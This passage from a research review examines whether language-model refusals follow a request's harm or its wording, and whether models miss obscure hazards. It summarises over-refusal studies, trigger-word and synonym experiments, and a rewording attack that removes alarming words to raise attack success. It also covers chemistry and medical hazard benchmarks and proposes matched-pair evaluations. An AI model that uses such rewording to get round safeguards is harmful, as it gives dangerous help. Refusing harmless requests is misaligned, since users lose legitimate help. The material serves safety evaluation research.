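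Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand. Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, came with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). With that prompt, it fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting and then answering. Without the prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. The model was the same in both cases, so much of this over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) came from the instructions and not from safety training alone. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and partially refused 2%. It refused all but one of the harmful ones.

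Llama 2 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but their errors are still instructive. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to explain killing "whether in a video game or in real life". It recognized the harmless setting and refused anyway, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the refusal. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Those questions contain hardly any violent words, which suggests GPT-4 was reacting to a forbidden topic more than to a trigger word. Over-refusal on its own is therefore weak evidence of lexical overfitting.

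XSTest also lacks one of the four groups, harmful questions in plain words. It can therefore show that a model is too sensitive to alarming words, but not that the model misses harm when those words are absent. This second failure matters most for obscure hazards.

### Adding a word that does not belong

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested both single-word designs on eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt at least ten times, which gives a refusal rate for every prompt. The judge counted a response as a refusal if the model said anywhere that it could not, would not or was not allowed to do what the user asked, even if it then helped. The rates therefore measure how often models said they were refusing, which can differ from how often they withheld help.

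For the first design, Zhang and colleagues added one unrelated word to each harmful prompt, drawn from a list of 99 harm words based on the categories in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time, a harm word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. The rise was smallest in the smallest Qwen model and largest in the largest Qwen model, where refusals went from 22% to about 71%. So greater size did not remove the sensitivity, at least within the range tested. Harm words at the start or in the middle of the prompt had the same or a smaller effect in every model.

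The researchers tested whether the models refused because they took the extra word for part of the request. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to name the word that had slipped in by accident. On the prompts where Qwen3.5-4B, the model they used to develop their methods, could do this reliably, adding a word at the end still raised its refusal rate by 33 points. They conclude that the model identifies the word as out of place and refuses anyway.

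This is less decisive than it sounds, because the model isn't told about an accident when it answers the prompt itself. In 98.6% of the refusals in a related test with harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. A person who received a request for a packing list that ended in the name of a sexual crime might also wonder what the sender meant. The design leaves the wording of the original request unchanged but gives the reader a reason to interpret it differently.

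Adding a stray word also makes a prompt look odd. The comparison across eight models used unaltered prompts as the baseline, so oddness could explain some of the rise in refusals. It can't explain most of the rise in Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers tested ten highly loaded words against matched neutral words by adding them to 20 harmless prompts that this model refused less than 1% of the time. The loaded words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than the neutral words did.

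The choice of prompts probably enlarged the effect. The researchers took the harmful prompts from a pool they had filtered to be hard to recognise by vocabulary, and kept only those that the models often answered. This left a lot of room for one extra word to increase refusals, whereas a model that already refuses nearly all of AdvBench could hardly refuse more of it. The range of 10 to 49 points applies to requests near the boundary between refusing and answering, and is weak evidence about requests far from it.

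### Replacing a word with a synonym

The second design avoids stray words. Zhang and colleagues started with OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and kept those that a model refused. For each request, a program deleted the words one at a time and used the model's internal state to find the word that contributed most to the refusal. Another model then proposed a synonym with no harmful associations to replace it. As a control, the researchers also replaced a word that had almost no influence on refusal.

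Replacing the loaded word lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while replacing the inert word changed it by at most 2 points, which is within the range of chance. The drop therefore isn't a side effect of editing the prompt.

Replacing a word with a milder synonym often makes the request milder too. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had a model that was not used in the drafting compare the two versions. It rated them as the same request for 61% of the edits to loaded words and 86% of the edits to inert ones. A second, more lenient judge accepted 79% and 97%. Among the edits that the first judge accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. That range is a better estimate of a single word's effect, but it still depends on a model's judgment, because no person checked the prompts.

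The same method works less well on harmful prompts, which are closer to the problem of obscure hazards. The most influential word usually named the harm, and for about a quarter of the prompts, the drafting model could not find a synonym without a harmful association. Better software may not remove this limit on the approach, because in some requests the loaded word cannot be replaced without also changing the harm.

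Where an edit was possible, it lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 11 points counting only the edits that the first judge accepted. The share of responses that a separate model rated as harmful rose by at most 4 points. Many of the responses that were no longer refusals apparently weren't harmful, perhaps because a model can answer cautiously without explicitly refusing.

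### Ranking words by their effect on refusal

To find the influential word in a prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each word pushes a model towards refusing. They based the measure on the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes at each position in the text. They read the state at the last two positions before the response begins, when the model has processed the whole prompt.

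They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each pair made up of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt p and pair w, they calculated

D(p, w) = h(p + harm word) − h(p + neutral word),

where h is the internal state. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, including the effect of having any stray word at all. Averaging D over all the prompts and pairs gives a direction μ, the way in which harm words in general shift the state. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the pair's own average shift pointed in nearly the same direction as μ. The three exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

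A word's score is the distance it moves the state along this direction:

score(w) = average over p of [h(p + w) − h(p)] · μ / (|μ| σ),

where σ is the normal spread of this measure across OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts. The researchers scored 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B by adding each one to 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile, below roughly 2,100 other words. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models react most strongly to the words that safety benchmarks repeat most. AdvBench has two dozen prompts about bombs, yet many sexual terms and slurs affect the model more strongly. This may be because "bomb" has many innocent uses, such as in history and film reviews, while a slur has few.

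The ranking predicts fairly well how adding a word changes refusal. The researchers added 40 words from across the range to new prompts that each model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the scores and the changes in refusal had a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, it was between 0.54 and 0.96. The direction also helps cause refusals. When the researchers pushed a model's state along that model's direction without changing the prompt, refusal rose by 4 to 39 points, while pushes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

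However, a word's score depends heavily on the prompts around it. When the researchers scored the same words on 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refused, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile and "hack" fell from the 99th to the 49th. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32. The ranking from ordinary prompts also predicted refusal less well, partly because it gave high positions to some technical words, such as "phytoplankton", that had no effect on refusal when added to a prompt. The measure is also sensitive to meaning. In XSTest, "kill" is the most influential word in both the harmless and the harmful questions, but the same direction separates the two sets almost perfectly.

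Rankings also differ between models. The other seven models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at between 0.36 and 0.76, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. An evaluator who uses one list of trigger words for every model will miss many of the words that matter for each. Guessing which words matter is not a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked 24 words, in six classes, that they expected to lower refusal, and none of the classes did.

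The rankings cover only English words and open models. Scoring requires access to a model's internal state, but evaluators could run the adding and replacing tests on a closed model.

### Rewording whole requests

*Intent Laundering* makes a much larger claim about wording. Golchin and Wetter had a model rewrite the 207 distinct prompts in AdvBench to remove all openly negative language while keeping the harmful intent. The mean attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. It rose from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Golchin and Wetter conclude in *The AI Safety Illusion* (2026), a shorter account of the work, that refusals are "largely overfitted to artificial triggering cues".

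If wording caused the whole rise on AdvBench, its effect would be about 84 points, several times what Zhang and colleagues found for swapping one synonym into a harmful prompt. Removing every loaded word should have a bigger effect than replacing one. But the rewriting also moved each request into a different setting, and no version changed only the words or only the setting. The models may have answered because the loaded words were gone, or because the new setting made the request seem innocent.

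The two explanations have different consequences for obscure hazards. If a model depends on loaded words, it will probably fail on any plainly worded request, including an honest question about a little-known danger. This would be lexical overfitting. Being fooled by an innocent-looking setting is also a safety failure, but a model with that weakness may still do well on a direct question in plain words.

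The scoring also has a problem, because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the responses. If it misclassified a rewritten prompt as keeping the original intent, it could repeat that mistake when judging the response. As a safeguard, the judge's instructions were to rate a response as safer if the rewritten prompt had lost the original intent.

Golchin and Wetter compared the judge with three human experts on 100 responses. The judge agreed with the experts' majority view of safety 90% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% of the time. On whether someone could use the response in practice, the figures were 94% and 77%. These results suggest that the judge is generally competent, but most of the sampled responses fell into one class, so a judge that gave every response the same label would also have agreed with the experts often. The comparison also did not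 test whether people would read the original and rewritten prompts as the same request.

The scoring rules also differed. An answer to an original prompt counted as a success if it was unsafe, while an answer to a rewritten prompt also had to be practical. The extra requirement made the rise only slightly smaller, since 88.16% of the answers to rewritten AdvBench prompts were unsafe and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical.

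A better experiment would use four versions of each request: the original, one with new words, one with a new setting, and one with both. People who had not seen the original would say what each version asks for. The researchers would also rewrite some harmless requests in the same ways to see whether rewriting reduces refusals in general. Without those comparisons, 84 points is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of wording in these models, and the true effect could be far lower.

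### Crossing harm with vocabulary

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, reports a four-group test that points the other way. It was pre-registered, meaning that Kwon fixed the list of trigger words and the make-up of the groups before looking at any refusals. Each group had 120 prompts from existing public datasets. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, half of them with a listed trigger word and half without. The harmless prompts that sounded alarming came from XSTest, and the plain ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, refused them at these rates:

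| | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Alarming words raise the refusal rate by 51 points among harmless prompts but don't change it among harmful ones. Harm raises the rate by 41 points among prompts with alarming words and by 92 points among plainly worded ones.

Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of refusal. If p is the probability of refusal, the fitted model is

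log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 5.12 × harmful + 2.20 × alarming,

where each factor is 1 or 0. Being harmful multiplies the odds of refusal by e^5.12, or about 167, and alarming vocabulary multiplies them by about 9.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the coefficient of 5.12. The model refused all 240 harmful prompts, so a coefficient of 10 or 20 would fit the data even better, and an ordinary regression has no finite best estimate. The fitting software must have kept the number finite, and other settings would have produced a different number.

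When a model refuses every harmful prompt, the test also can't detect whether trigger words make it more likely to refuse them. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without. Harm was again the stronger factor, with a coefficient of 2.83 against 0.55 for vocabulary, which multiply the odds of refusal by about 17 and 1.7. The 7-point gap between the harmful groups is too small to interpret. With 120 prompts in each group, its margin of error is about 12 points, so the true effect of the words could be zero or almost 20 points.

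Kwon's comparison of the two harmful groups is better controlled, because all the prompts come from AdvBench and share its style. The harmless groups come from different datasets, which differ in much more than vocabulary, so Kwon calls the 51-point gap between them an upper bound on the effect of vocabulary. Only 54 harmless questions in XSTest contained a listed trigger word, so Kwon drew on the full set, and some prompts in the "alarming" group contain none of the listed words.

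Kwon noted the prompts' severity but did not match it across the groups. The results could therefore hide an effect of trigger words if the harmful prompts without them were more dangerous on average, or show a false effect if those prompts were less dangerous. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, so the 240 harmful prompts probably test far fewer distinct intents.

A bigger difficulty is that Kwon's "plain" harmful prompts obviously describe wrongdoing, even though they contain no word from Kwon's list. Examples include destroying a boss's car and committing insider trading, and *Intent Laundering* gives "commit insider trading" as an example of a triggering phrase. This partly reconciles the two studies. Kwon compared prompts with and without certain words, while Golchin and Wetter removed every cue they could find and also changed the setting. Neither study shows how often models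 refuse a direct request for something dangerous when no word in it suggests a crime.

Kwon's result counts against the simplest form of lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to refuse only the listed words. Such a model would have answered the harmful prompts that lacked those words, and neither tested model did so consistently. But the result doesn't distinguish a model that learned AdvBench's topics from one with a general concept of harm, because both would have refused those prompts.

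### How harmless wording becomes a cue for refusal

None of these experiments shows where the sensitivity to words comes from. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test whether safety training creates it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by training models to refuse and recording what else they began to refuse.

Harmful requests usually contain a lot of harmless language. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of training prompts. For example, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a question about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. The researchers call this harmless remainder a "refusal trigger", which is confusing because a trigger word is usually an alarming one.

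They then trained a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed most of its refusals. The training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = α × (error on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless prompts paired with answers).

Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless remainders. After learning only from refusals (α = 1), it refused all of them. When harmless examples had most of the weight (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. The researchers also rewrote the remainders to be progressively less like the training prompts. With α = 0.2, refusals fell to 45% on the least similar version. The model had apparently learned to respond not only to the harm in a request but also to the harmless topics and phrases around it.

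In another of the study's tests, the same model was trained on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and it then refused 96% of school maths problems and 57% of ordinary chat requests. A model that refuses so many unrelated requests would probably refuse many of the remainders whatever they contained. The decline from 71% to 45% is more informative because it suggests that similarity to the training prompts matters. However, the most distant versions were also shorter and vaguer, which could itself have affected refusal. The study used older, small models and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

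If the finding holds, training on famous harms would make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests on related subjects, such as a question about filing cabinets. It would not teach the model to refuse a harmful request about an obscure subject, because that request would share neither the alarming words nor the harmless context of the training prompts. Xue and colleagues did not test obscure harms, so this is only a prediction.

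### How large the word effect is

The studies use different models and prompts, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. The table gives each effect as a percentage-point change in refusal rate. For the synonym tests, it includes only the edited prompts that Zhang and colleagues' first judge accepted as making the same request.

| Comparison | Models | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording changes** | | |
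| Unrelated harm word added to a harmful prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Eight open models | +10 to +49 |
| Loaded word replaced in a harmless prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Eight open models | −2 to −16 |
| Loaded word replaced in a harmful prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Eight open models | −1 to −11 |
| Harmful prompts with trigger words instead of without (Kwon) | Qwen2.5-1.5B; SmolLM2-1.7B | 0; +7 |
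| **Harm changes** | | |
| Harmful instead of harmless, similar wording (Röttger and colleagues) | GPT-4 | +91 |
| Harmful instead of harmless, both alarming (Kwon) | Qwen2.5-1.5B; SmolLM2-1.7B | +41; +54 |
| Harmful instead of harmless, both alarming (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | +10 |

In most of these comparisons, changing whether a request is harmful affects refusal several times as much as changing its wording. Changing the harm usually moves refusal by 40 points or more, while changing one word without changing the request moves it by 16 points at most. The larger figures for added words probably arise partly because those words change how the model interprets the request.

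The exception is Qwen3.5-4B, in the last row. It refused 98.6% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts and 88.6% of its hardest harmless ones, so the harm itself made little difference. OR-Bench includes those harmless prompts because models tend to refuse them, which makes the effect of harm look smaller than it would on a fairer sample. Still, refusing so many of them shows that the model relies heavily on how a request sounds.

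Refusals in these models therefore depend on more than wording, but wording affects them enough to distort a comparison of famous and obscure hazards. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests about famous hazards and 85% of requests about obscure ones, and the famous requests use more alarming language. One loaded word per prompt could produce the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend controlling vocabulary in safety evaluations, which here means writing both sets of requests in equally plain or equally alarming words. An evaluator with access to the model's internal state can also use it to score the words and check that the sets match.

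A large harm effect also doesn't prove that the model has a general concept of harm. Most of the harmful prompts came from general safety benchmarks, and a model that had only learned a long list of forbidden topics would refuse them too.

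## Comparing famous and obscure hazards of equal danger

A model may refuse requests about famous hazards more often than requests about obscure ones for reasons other than fame, even when the wording is equally plain. The famous hazards may be more dangerous. Or the model may have learned so little about an obscure hazard that its answer would be useless, so its failure to refuse matters less. To isolate the effect of fame, an evaluator has to compare equally dangerous hazards, using requests of the same form whose answers would be about equally useful.

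### Building matched pairs

The evaluator could first ask specialists in one field to list hazards and rate the severity of each. The specialists should rate the parts of severity separately, without seeing any measure of fame. The evaluator then looks up each hazard's Wikipedia page views, keeps the most and least viewed hazards, and pairs each famous one with an obscure one that has nearly the same severity rating.

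Both requests in a pair should ask for the same kind of help, which is simplest to arrange with a template that has a blank for the hazard. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses closely matched requests to study harm. In one pair, the harmful request is for help embezzling an employer's funds, and the harmless one is for help handling those funds honestly. The study also includes a series of five similar requests in which the user's intent gets steadily worse. A comparison of famous and obscure hazards would use the same method but keep the level of harm fixed and change only how well known the hazard is.

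A template can't remove every difference in wording, because the name of a famous hazard has alarming associations of its own. The evaluator therefore also needs to test notorious subjects that do little damage, using the same template. If the model refuses these too, it is reacting at least partly to notoriety. Obscure, harmless subjects show how often the model refuses a subject merely because it is unfamiliar.

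Usefulness is the hardest of the three to match. There are already many public accounts of a famous hazard, so a model's answer may add little. A correct answer about an obscure hazard might add a lot, but the model is also more likely to get it wrong. The specialists should therefore rate how much a correct answer would add, and the evaluator should record refusals separately from the quality of the answers. Harmless questions about each hazard, such as its history or the rules for storing it, give some idea of how much the model knows.

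The design would also work outside the sciences. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) notes that real crime includes hundreds of types of offence, while much earlier research tested only a few, such as making dangerous chemical or biological agents. Many of the neglected offences are presumably obscure, and some cause serious harm.

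### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 prompts for each combination of fame and danger, and a model refuses this many:

| | Famous | Obscure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Harmless | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Difference | 65 | 55 | 10 |

The model refuses famous dangers 35 percentage points more often than obscure ones. But it also refuses famous harmless items 25 points more often than obscure harmless ones, although it should answer both. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a general tendency to refuse famous subjects. The model refuses dangerous items 65 points more often than harmless ones when the subject is famous and 55 points more often when it is obscure, so its ability to tell them apart is only 10 points worse on obscure subjects.

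A developer could raise the model's refusal rate by 25 percentage points on all obscure subjects, but the model would be no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. It would refuse 85% of the dangerous requests about obscure subjects, but also 30% of the harmless ones, up from 5%.

The 10 points are less certain than the 35. With 100 prompts per cell, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 11 points for the 35-point gap. For the difference between the two gaps it is

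1.96 × √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 100] ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 840 prompts per cell. This calculation treats the prompts as independent. Good matching would reduce the number needed, and near-duplicates would increase it. The subtraction is also rough because a refusal rate of 95% has little room to rise, which limits how large the gap among dangerous requests can be.

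### Missed recognition and missed refusal

The model in the example fails to refuse 40 of the obscure dangers. It may not have recognised them as dangerous, or it may have recognised them and helped anyway. Suppose a separate test finds that it recognises 70 of the 100:

| Obscure dangers | Refused | Not refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised (70) | 58 | 12 | 83% |
| Not recognised (30) | 2 | 28 | 7% |

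If the model had recognised all 100 and refused them at the rate it refuses those it does recognise, its refusal rate would be 58/70, or 82.9%. The 35-point gap then splits into

missed recognition: 82.9 − 60 = 22.9 points

missed refusal: 95 − 82.9 = 12.1 points.

Missed recognition explains about 23 of the 35 points, or nearly two thirds. The 7% refusal rate for unrecognised dangers is close to the 5% rate for obscure harmless items, which is consistent with the model mistaking unrecognised dangers for harmless items.

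The calculation assumes that the model recognises nearly all the famous dangers, and that it would refuse the 30 unrecognised ones at the usual rate once it knew what they were. The second assumption could be wrong, because those 30 may be harder cases in other ways. If the model would refuse all 30 once it knew the dangers, missed recognition would account for 28 points, the most it can explain. The evaluator can test the second assumption by stating the danger in each prompt and counting how many of the 30 the model then refuses.

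The comparison also requires measuring whether the model recognizes a hazard, and the obvious methods produce different results. One method is to ask the model in a separate conversation. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), the model rates a request's harm from 1 to 5 and predicts whether it will refuse, then receives the same request in a new conversation with no memory of the rating. The study has 300 basic requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm, but the most harmful ones come from AdvBench, so they mostly test recognition of familiar harms.

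Another method is to check the response itself for signs that the model recognised the hazard. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take both images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately. The judge receives a human-written description of the hazard where one exists, and checks whether the response shows awareness of the hazard, whether or not the model goes on to help. A refusal that shows no awareness counts as "blind". This method catches models that refuse without understanding, but it can miss recognition in a model trained to refuse in one short sentence. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) similarly sorts harmful answers by whether they acknowledge the harm, and cautions that this label does not measure what the model recognised internally.

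### Chemicals that models recognise and still help with

The most direct test of the two failures comes from chemistry. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 100 compounds that official or scientific records list as risky and 200 reference compounds that had been inactive in every toxicity test run on them. In separate conversations, they asked each model to identify a compound and to help make or obtain it. They labelled the answers by hand.

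The models mentioned regulatory status, such as legal control, 64.9% of the time when they identified risky compounds and 5.5% of the time when they identified reference compounds. They gave substantial practical help with 74.8% of the risky compounds and 90.5% of the reference ones. They therefore helped less with risky compounds, but this difference was much smaller than the difference in how often they mentioned regulatory status.

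Shao and colleagues then matched each model's two answers about the same risky compound. Models helped in 73.2% of the 1,428 cases where they had mentioned regulatory status and in 77.8% of the 772 cases where they had not. The difference is under 5 points, with a 95% interval from 17 points less help to 8 points more when they had mentioned it. By the worked example's method, if the models had mentioned regulatory status every time and still helped at the 73.2% rate, their overall rate of help would have fallen by only 1.6 points, from 74.8%, so on this measure nearly all of the problem is missed refusal.

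But mentions of regulatory status are a poor measure of recognition. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues gave eight models four compounds that regulators list as precursors, meaning ingredients for making something else. When asked only to identify the compounds, the models called them precursors in 4 of 64 answers. When asked directly, they did so in 44 of 64. The models may therefore have recognized the compound's status in many of the 772 cases where they didn't mention it. The direct question can overstate recognition because it suggests its own answer, so a test of recognition needs harmless controls, as a test of refusal does. Only 7 of the 64 direct answers cited a suitable regulation, and some gave a general hazard, such as corrosiveness, instead of the legal reason.

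The average also hides large differences between models. Kimi K2.6 mentioned regulatory status in 85% of its identifications and gave practical help in 96% of its answers to the other request. Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned it in 81% and helped in 10%. The two models had learned similar facts about the compounds but had learned to act on them very differently, so more chemical knowledge would probably not make Kimi K2.6, at least, much more likely to refuse.

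The study also tested separate safety filters. Across several ways of presenting the same requests, Llama Guard blocked 26.0% of those about 13 risky compounds and 34.1% of those about 13 harmless ones. Without the harmless controls, the 26.0% rate could have been mistaken for partial protection.

None of this compares famous with obscure compounds, because Shao and colleagues did not measure how well known each compound is. The risky group probably contains both household names and compounds that only chemists would recognise. Dividing those 100 compounds by page views and repeating the analysis would be worthwhile, since missed recognition should be more common among the obscure ones.

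### Specialist hazards in science and medicine

*SoSBench* is larger and more clearly about specialist knowledge, with 500 prompts in each of six fields: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. It takes hazardous terms from national and international regulations, adds other names for them, and puts them into request templates, some taken from AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini then varied the prompts while keeping the scientific terms. Of the 26 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 84.9% of the prompts and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%.

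These rates are far above those of the same kind of model on AdvBench, but some of the difference comes from how the makers chose the prompts. They ran candidate prompts through three small, weakly protected models and kept only those that drew a harmful answer from at least one. AdvBench had no such filter. The filter must have raised the failure rate by removing prompts that even weak models refuse. It may also have removed the most obscure hazards, because small models would know too little about them to give a harmful answer. It is hard to say how these two effects balance.

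The templates from AdvBench made a better comparison possible. An evaluator could put a famous hazard and an obscure one into the same template and send both to the model before any further rewriting. An evaluator could also use the collection of alternative names to compare better-known and lesser-known names for the same hazard, which would keep severity constant. Neither comparison would need new hazards, though the second would not separate the effect of a name's fame from that of its vocabulary.

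*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a medical benchmark of 1,100 dangerous queries in realistic clinical, educational or technical settings. The queries fall into ten categories of 110 each, including deliberate overdose, drug interactions, covert poisoning, and chemical and biological weapons. Language models drafted the queries and people revised them. GPT-5 judged the responses of 15 models.

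Among the closed models, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the queries, GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8% and Grok-4.3 to 8.7%. Most of the models adapted for medicine did worse, and the highest rate was 62.7%. The low rates for the best closed models suggest that specialist hazards do not always defeat refusal training. They do not prove that those models recognise the hazards, because the benchmark has no matching harmless queries and a model that refused every medical question would do even better.

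The ten categories have equal numbers of queries, but they aren't matched for severity, as a fair comparison between better-known and lesser-known harms would require. Each query has a severity label (451 are critical, 450 high, 162 medium and 37 low), and nothing ensures that the labels are distributed evenly across the categories. The benchmark doesn't measure fame either. Drug interactions, arguably a less notorious subject than poisoning or weapons, come first among the weak areas of GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, GPT-5.3's 0.2% rate means about two unsafe answers in 1,100, far too few to rank its weaknesses. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which are among the most famous harms, are among the three weakest areas for 8 of the 15 models. If fame affects these results, other differences between the categories are large enough to hide its effect.

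Specialist knowledge evidently doesn't ensure that a model will refuse dangerous requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, while UltraMedical, a version with further medical training, gave them to 61.2%. Medical training should make medical hazards easier to recognise, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the rise. However, further training of any kind can weaken a model's refusals, and another medical version of the same model had a rate of only 4.8%. *SoSBench* likewise reports that open models specialised in science are much less safe than general ones.

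### A taboo subject compared with hazardous biology

Famous but harmless items are rare in these studies. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) comes closest to including one, a drug that is illegal and culturally taboo in the United States but has low toxicity. If a model refuses questions based on danger, it should refuse those about hazardous biology more often than those about this drug.

Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, refused 91% of the prompts about hazardous biology and none of those about the drug. Gemma 2 2B, a model of similar size, refused none of the prompts about hazardous biology but 25% or 50% of those about producing the drug, depending on how long its answers could be. DeLeeuw suggests that refusals in some models follow legality and cultural prominence more than biological danger.

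The evidence for this is very limited. DeLeeuw did the work at a weekend hackathon, and the drug comparison has only three or four prompts per cell. A refusal rate of 50% here probably means two refusals out of four, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%. A model that refuses none of four prompts could still refuse about half of all such prompts. A repeat with 27 prompts about two drugs gave results in the same direction, but DeLeeuw describes these cells as pilot findings.

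Gemma's result also depends on the form of the prompts. The original comparison did not match the biology and drug requests in form, and many of the biology prompts were more like labels for a type of hazard than requests a person would write. Gemma refused none of the 22 hazardous biology prompts, giving vague, non-committal answers instead. When DeLeeuw gave it 100 explicit prompts about hazardous biology, it refused 67% of them. This is higher than its refusal rate for the drug, so the reversal disappears.

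The danger is also less clear-cut than the labels suggest. DeLeeuw wrote the public examples to be suitable for a university biology lecture. One example labelled as adjacent to hazard is about how the features of airborne diseases affect public health planning. A model that refuses 91% of such prompts may be refusing many it should answer. Llama also refused 30% of the plainly harmless biology prompts. Two other small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, refused 83% and 87% of them, so they may be refusing prompts largely because they are about biology.

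A better study might separate legality from fame by comparing drugs in the same US legal category. In one such comparison, the same Gemma model refused 33% of prompts about producing the taboo drug and none about producing the other drug. Legal status alone can't explain this difference, but a single refusal could account for it. A few hundred prompts for each drug would make the comparison informative.

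### Drugs that are too new to be famous

New drugs offer a natural test of obscurity because almost nobody has written about them when they first appear. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) reports in *New psychoactive substances* (2025) that every year authorities detect new compounds that international drug conventions do not control, many of them potent. An evaluator could pair an established drug with a newer one of the same type and similar danger. The newer drug would be rare in the training text, or absent if it appeared after the developer collected that text.

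Pairing an older drug with a new one is difficult because toxicologists know less about the new drug, so their severity ratings for it will be less certain. The older drug is also usually controlled, while the new one may not be, so a model that refuses only requests about the older drug might be responding to its legal status rather than its fame. The evaluator could compare refusals for new drugs shortly before and after a country bans them, or use pairs in which both drugs are legal or both are banned.

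There is little direct evidence so far. Shao and colleagues cite a 2026 study of new psychoactive substances by de Araujo and colleagues, which found that models restricted openly illegal requests more than other technical questions. Shao and colleagues' own tests showed a similar contrast. Some models that seldom gave practical help with a compound nearly always answered another technical question about it. Because this difference depends on the type of request, an evaluator who used one type for established drugs and another for new ones could easily mistake it for an effect of fame.

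Shao and colleagues also tested a program that recognises risky compounds by their similarity to ones already on official lists. For each compound, the program could use only records from before authorities banned it. It flagged 57 of 58 compounds whose basic structure was already on the lists, but only 33 of 49 whose structure was new. The program isn't a language model and doesn't refuse anything, but its results illustrate how a system that relies on resemblance can miss hazards that don't look like old ones. An evaluator could also use dates to test a language model, by comparing how it handles hazards that became known before and after its training data ends.

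### Harms that are famous in one country

Evaluators can also test obscurity with harms that are well known in only one country, provided they separate the language of a request from the local knowledge it involves. Most of the older evidence concerns language alone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised one widely used model's rate of failed safeguards from under 1% to 79%. More recently, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tend to lag only slightly behind those in English, by an amount that depends on the type of harm.

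*How I Aligned Your Model* changes the local knowledge while keeping the language fixed. The researchers removed the harmful terms from 200 HarmBench requests and translated the remaining templates into 59 other languages. They filled the gaps with a generic target or group in some versions and a real one from the culture concerned in others. They also made harmless versions of the same templates.

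Local names made most models slightly safer. In paired tests, attack success fell for five of seven models on the HarmBench requests and for six of seven on a second set. It rose for Apertus-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Olmo. This suggests that refusals do not depend heavily on a hazard's fame in English, because if they did, local names should have raised attack success for nearly every model.

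One reason may be that the local names weren't obscure to the models. A language model, Gemma 4, generated the lists of local groups, events and institutions, so a model already knew every name on them. The lists probably omit harms known only to local people, which would be the strongest test.

The researchers put more weight on the finding that, with the wording held fixed, local and generic names caused failures about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the behaviours that failed with either kind of name, only 40% to 45% failed with both. About 45% of the rest failed only with local names, so a test using only generic names would have missed roughly a quarter of all the failing behaviours.

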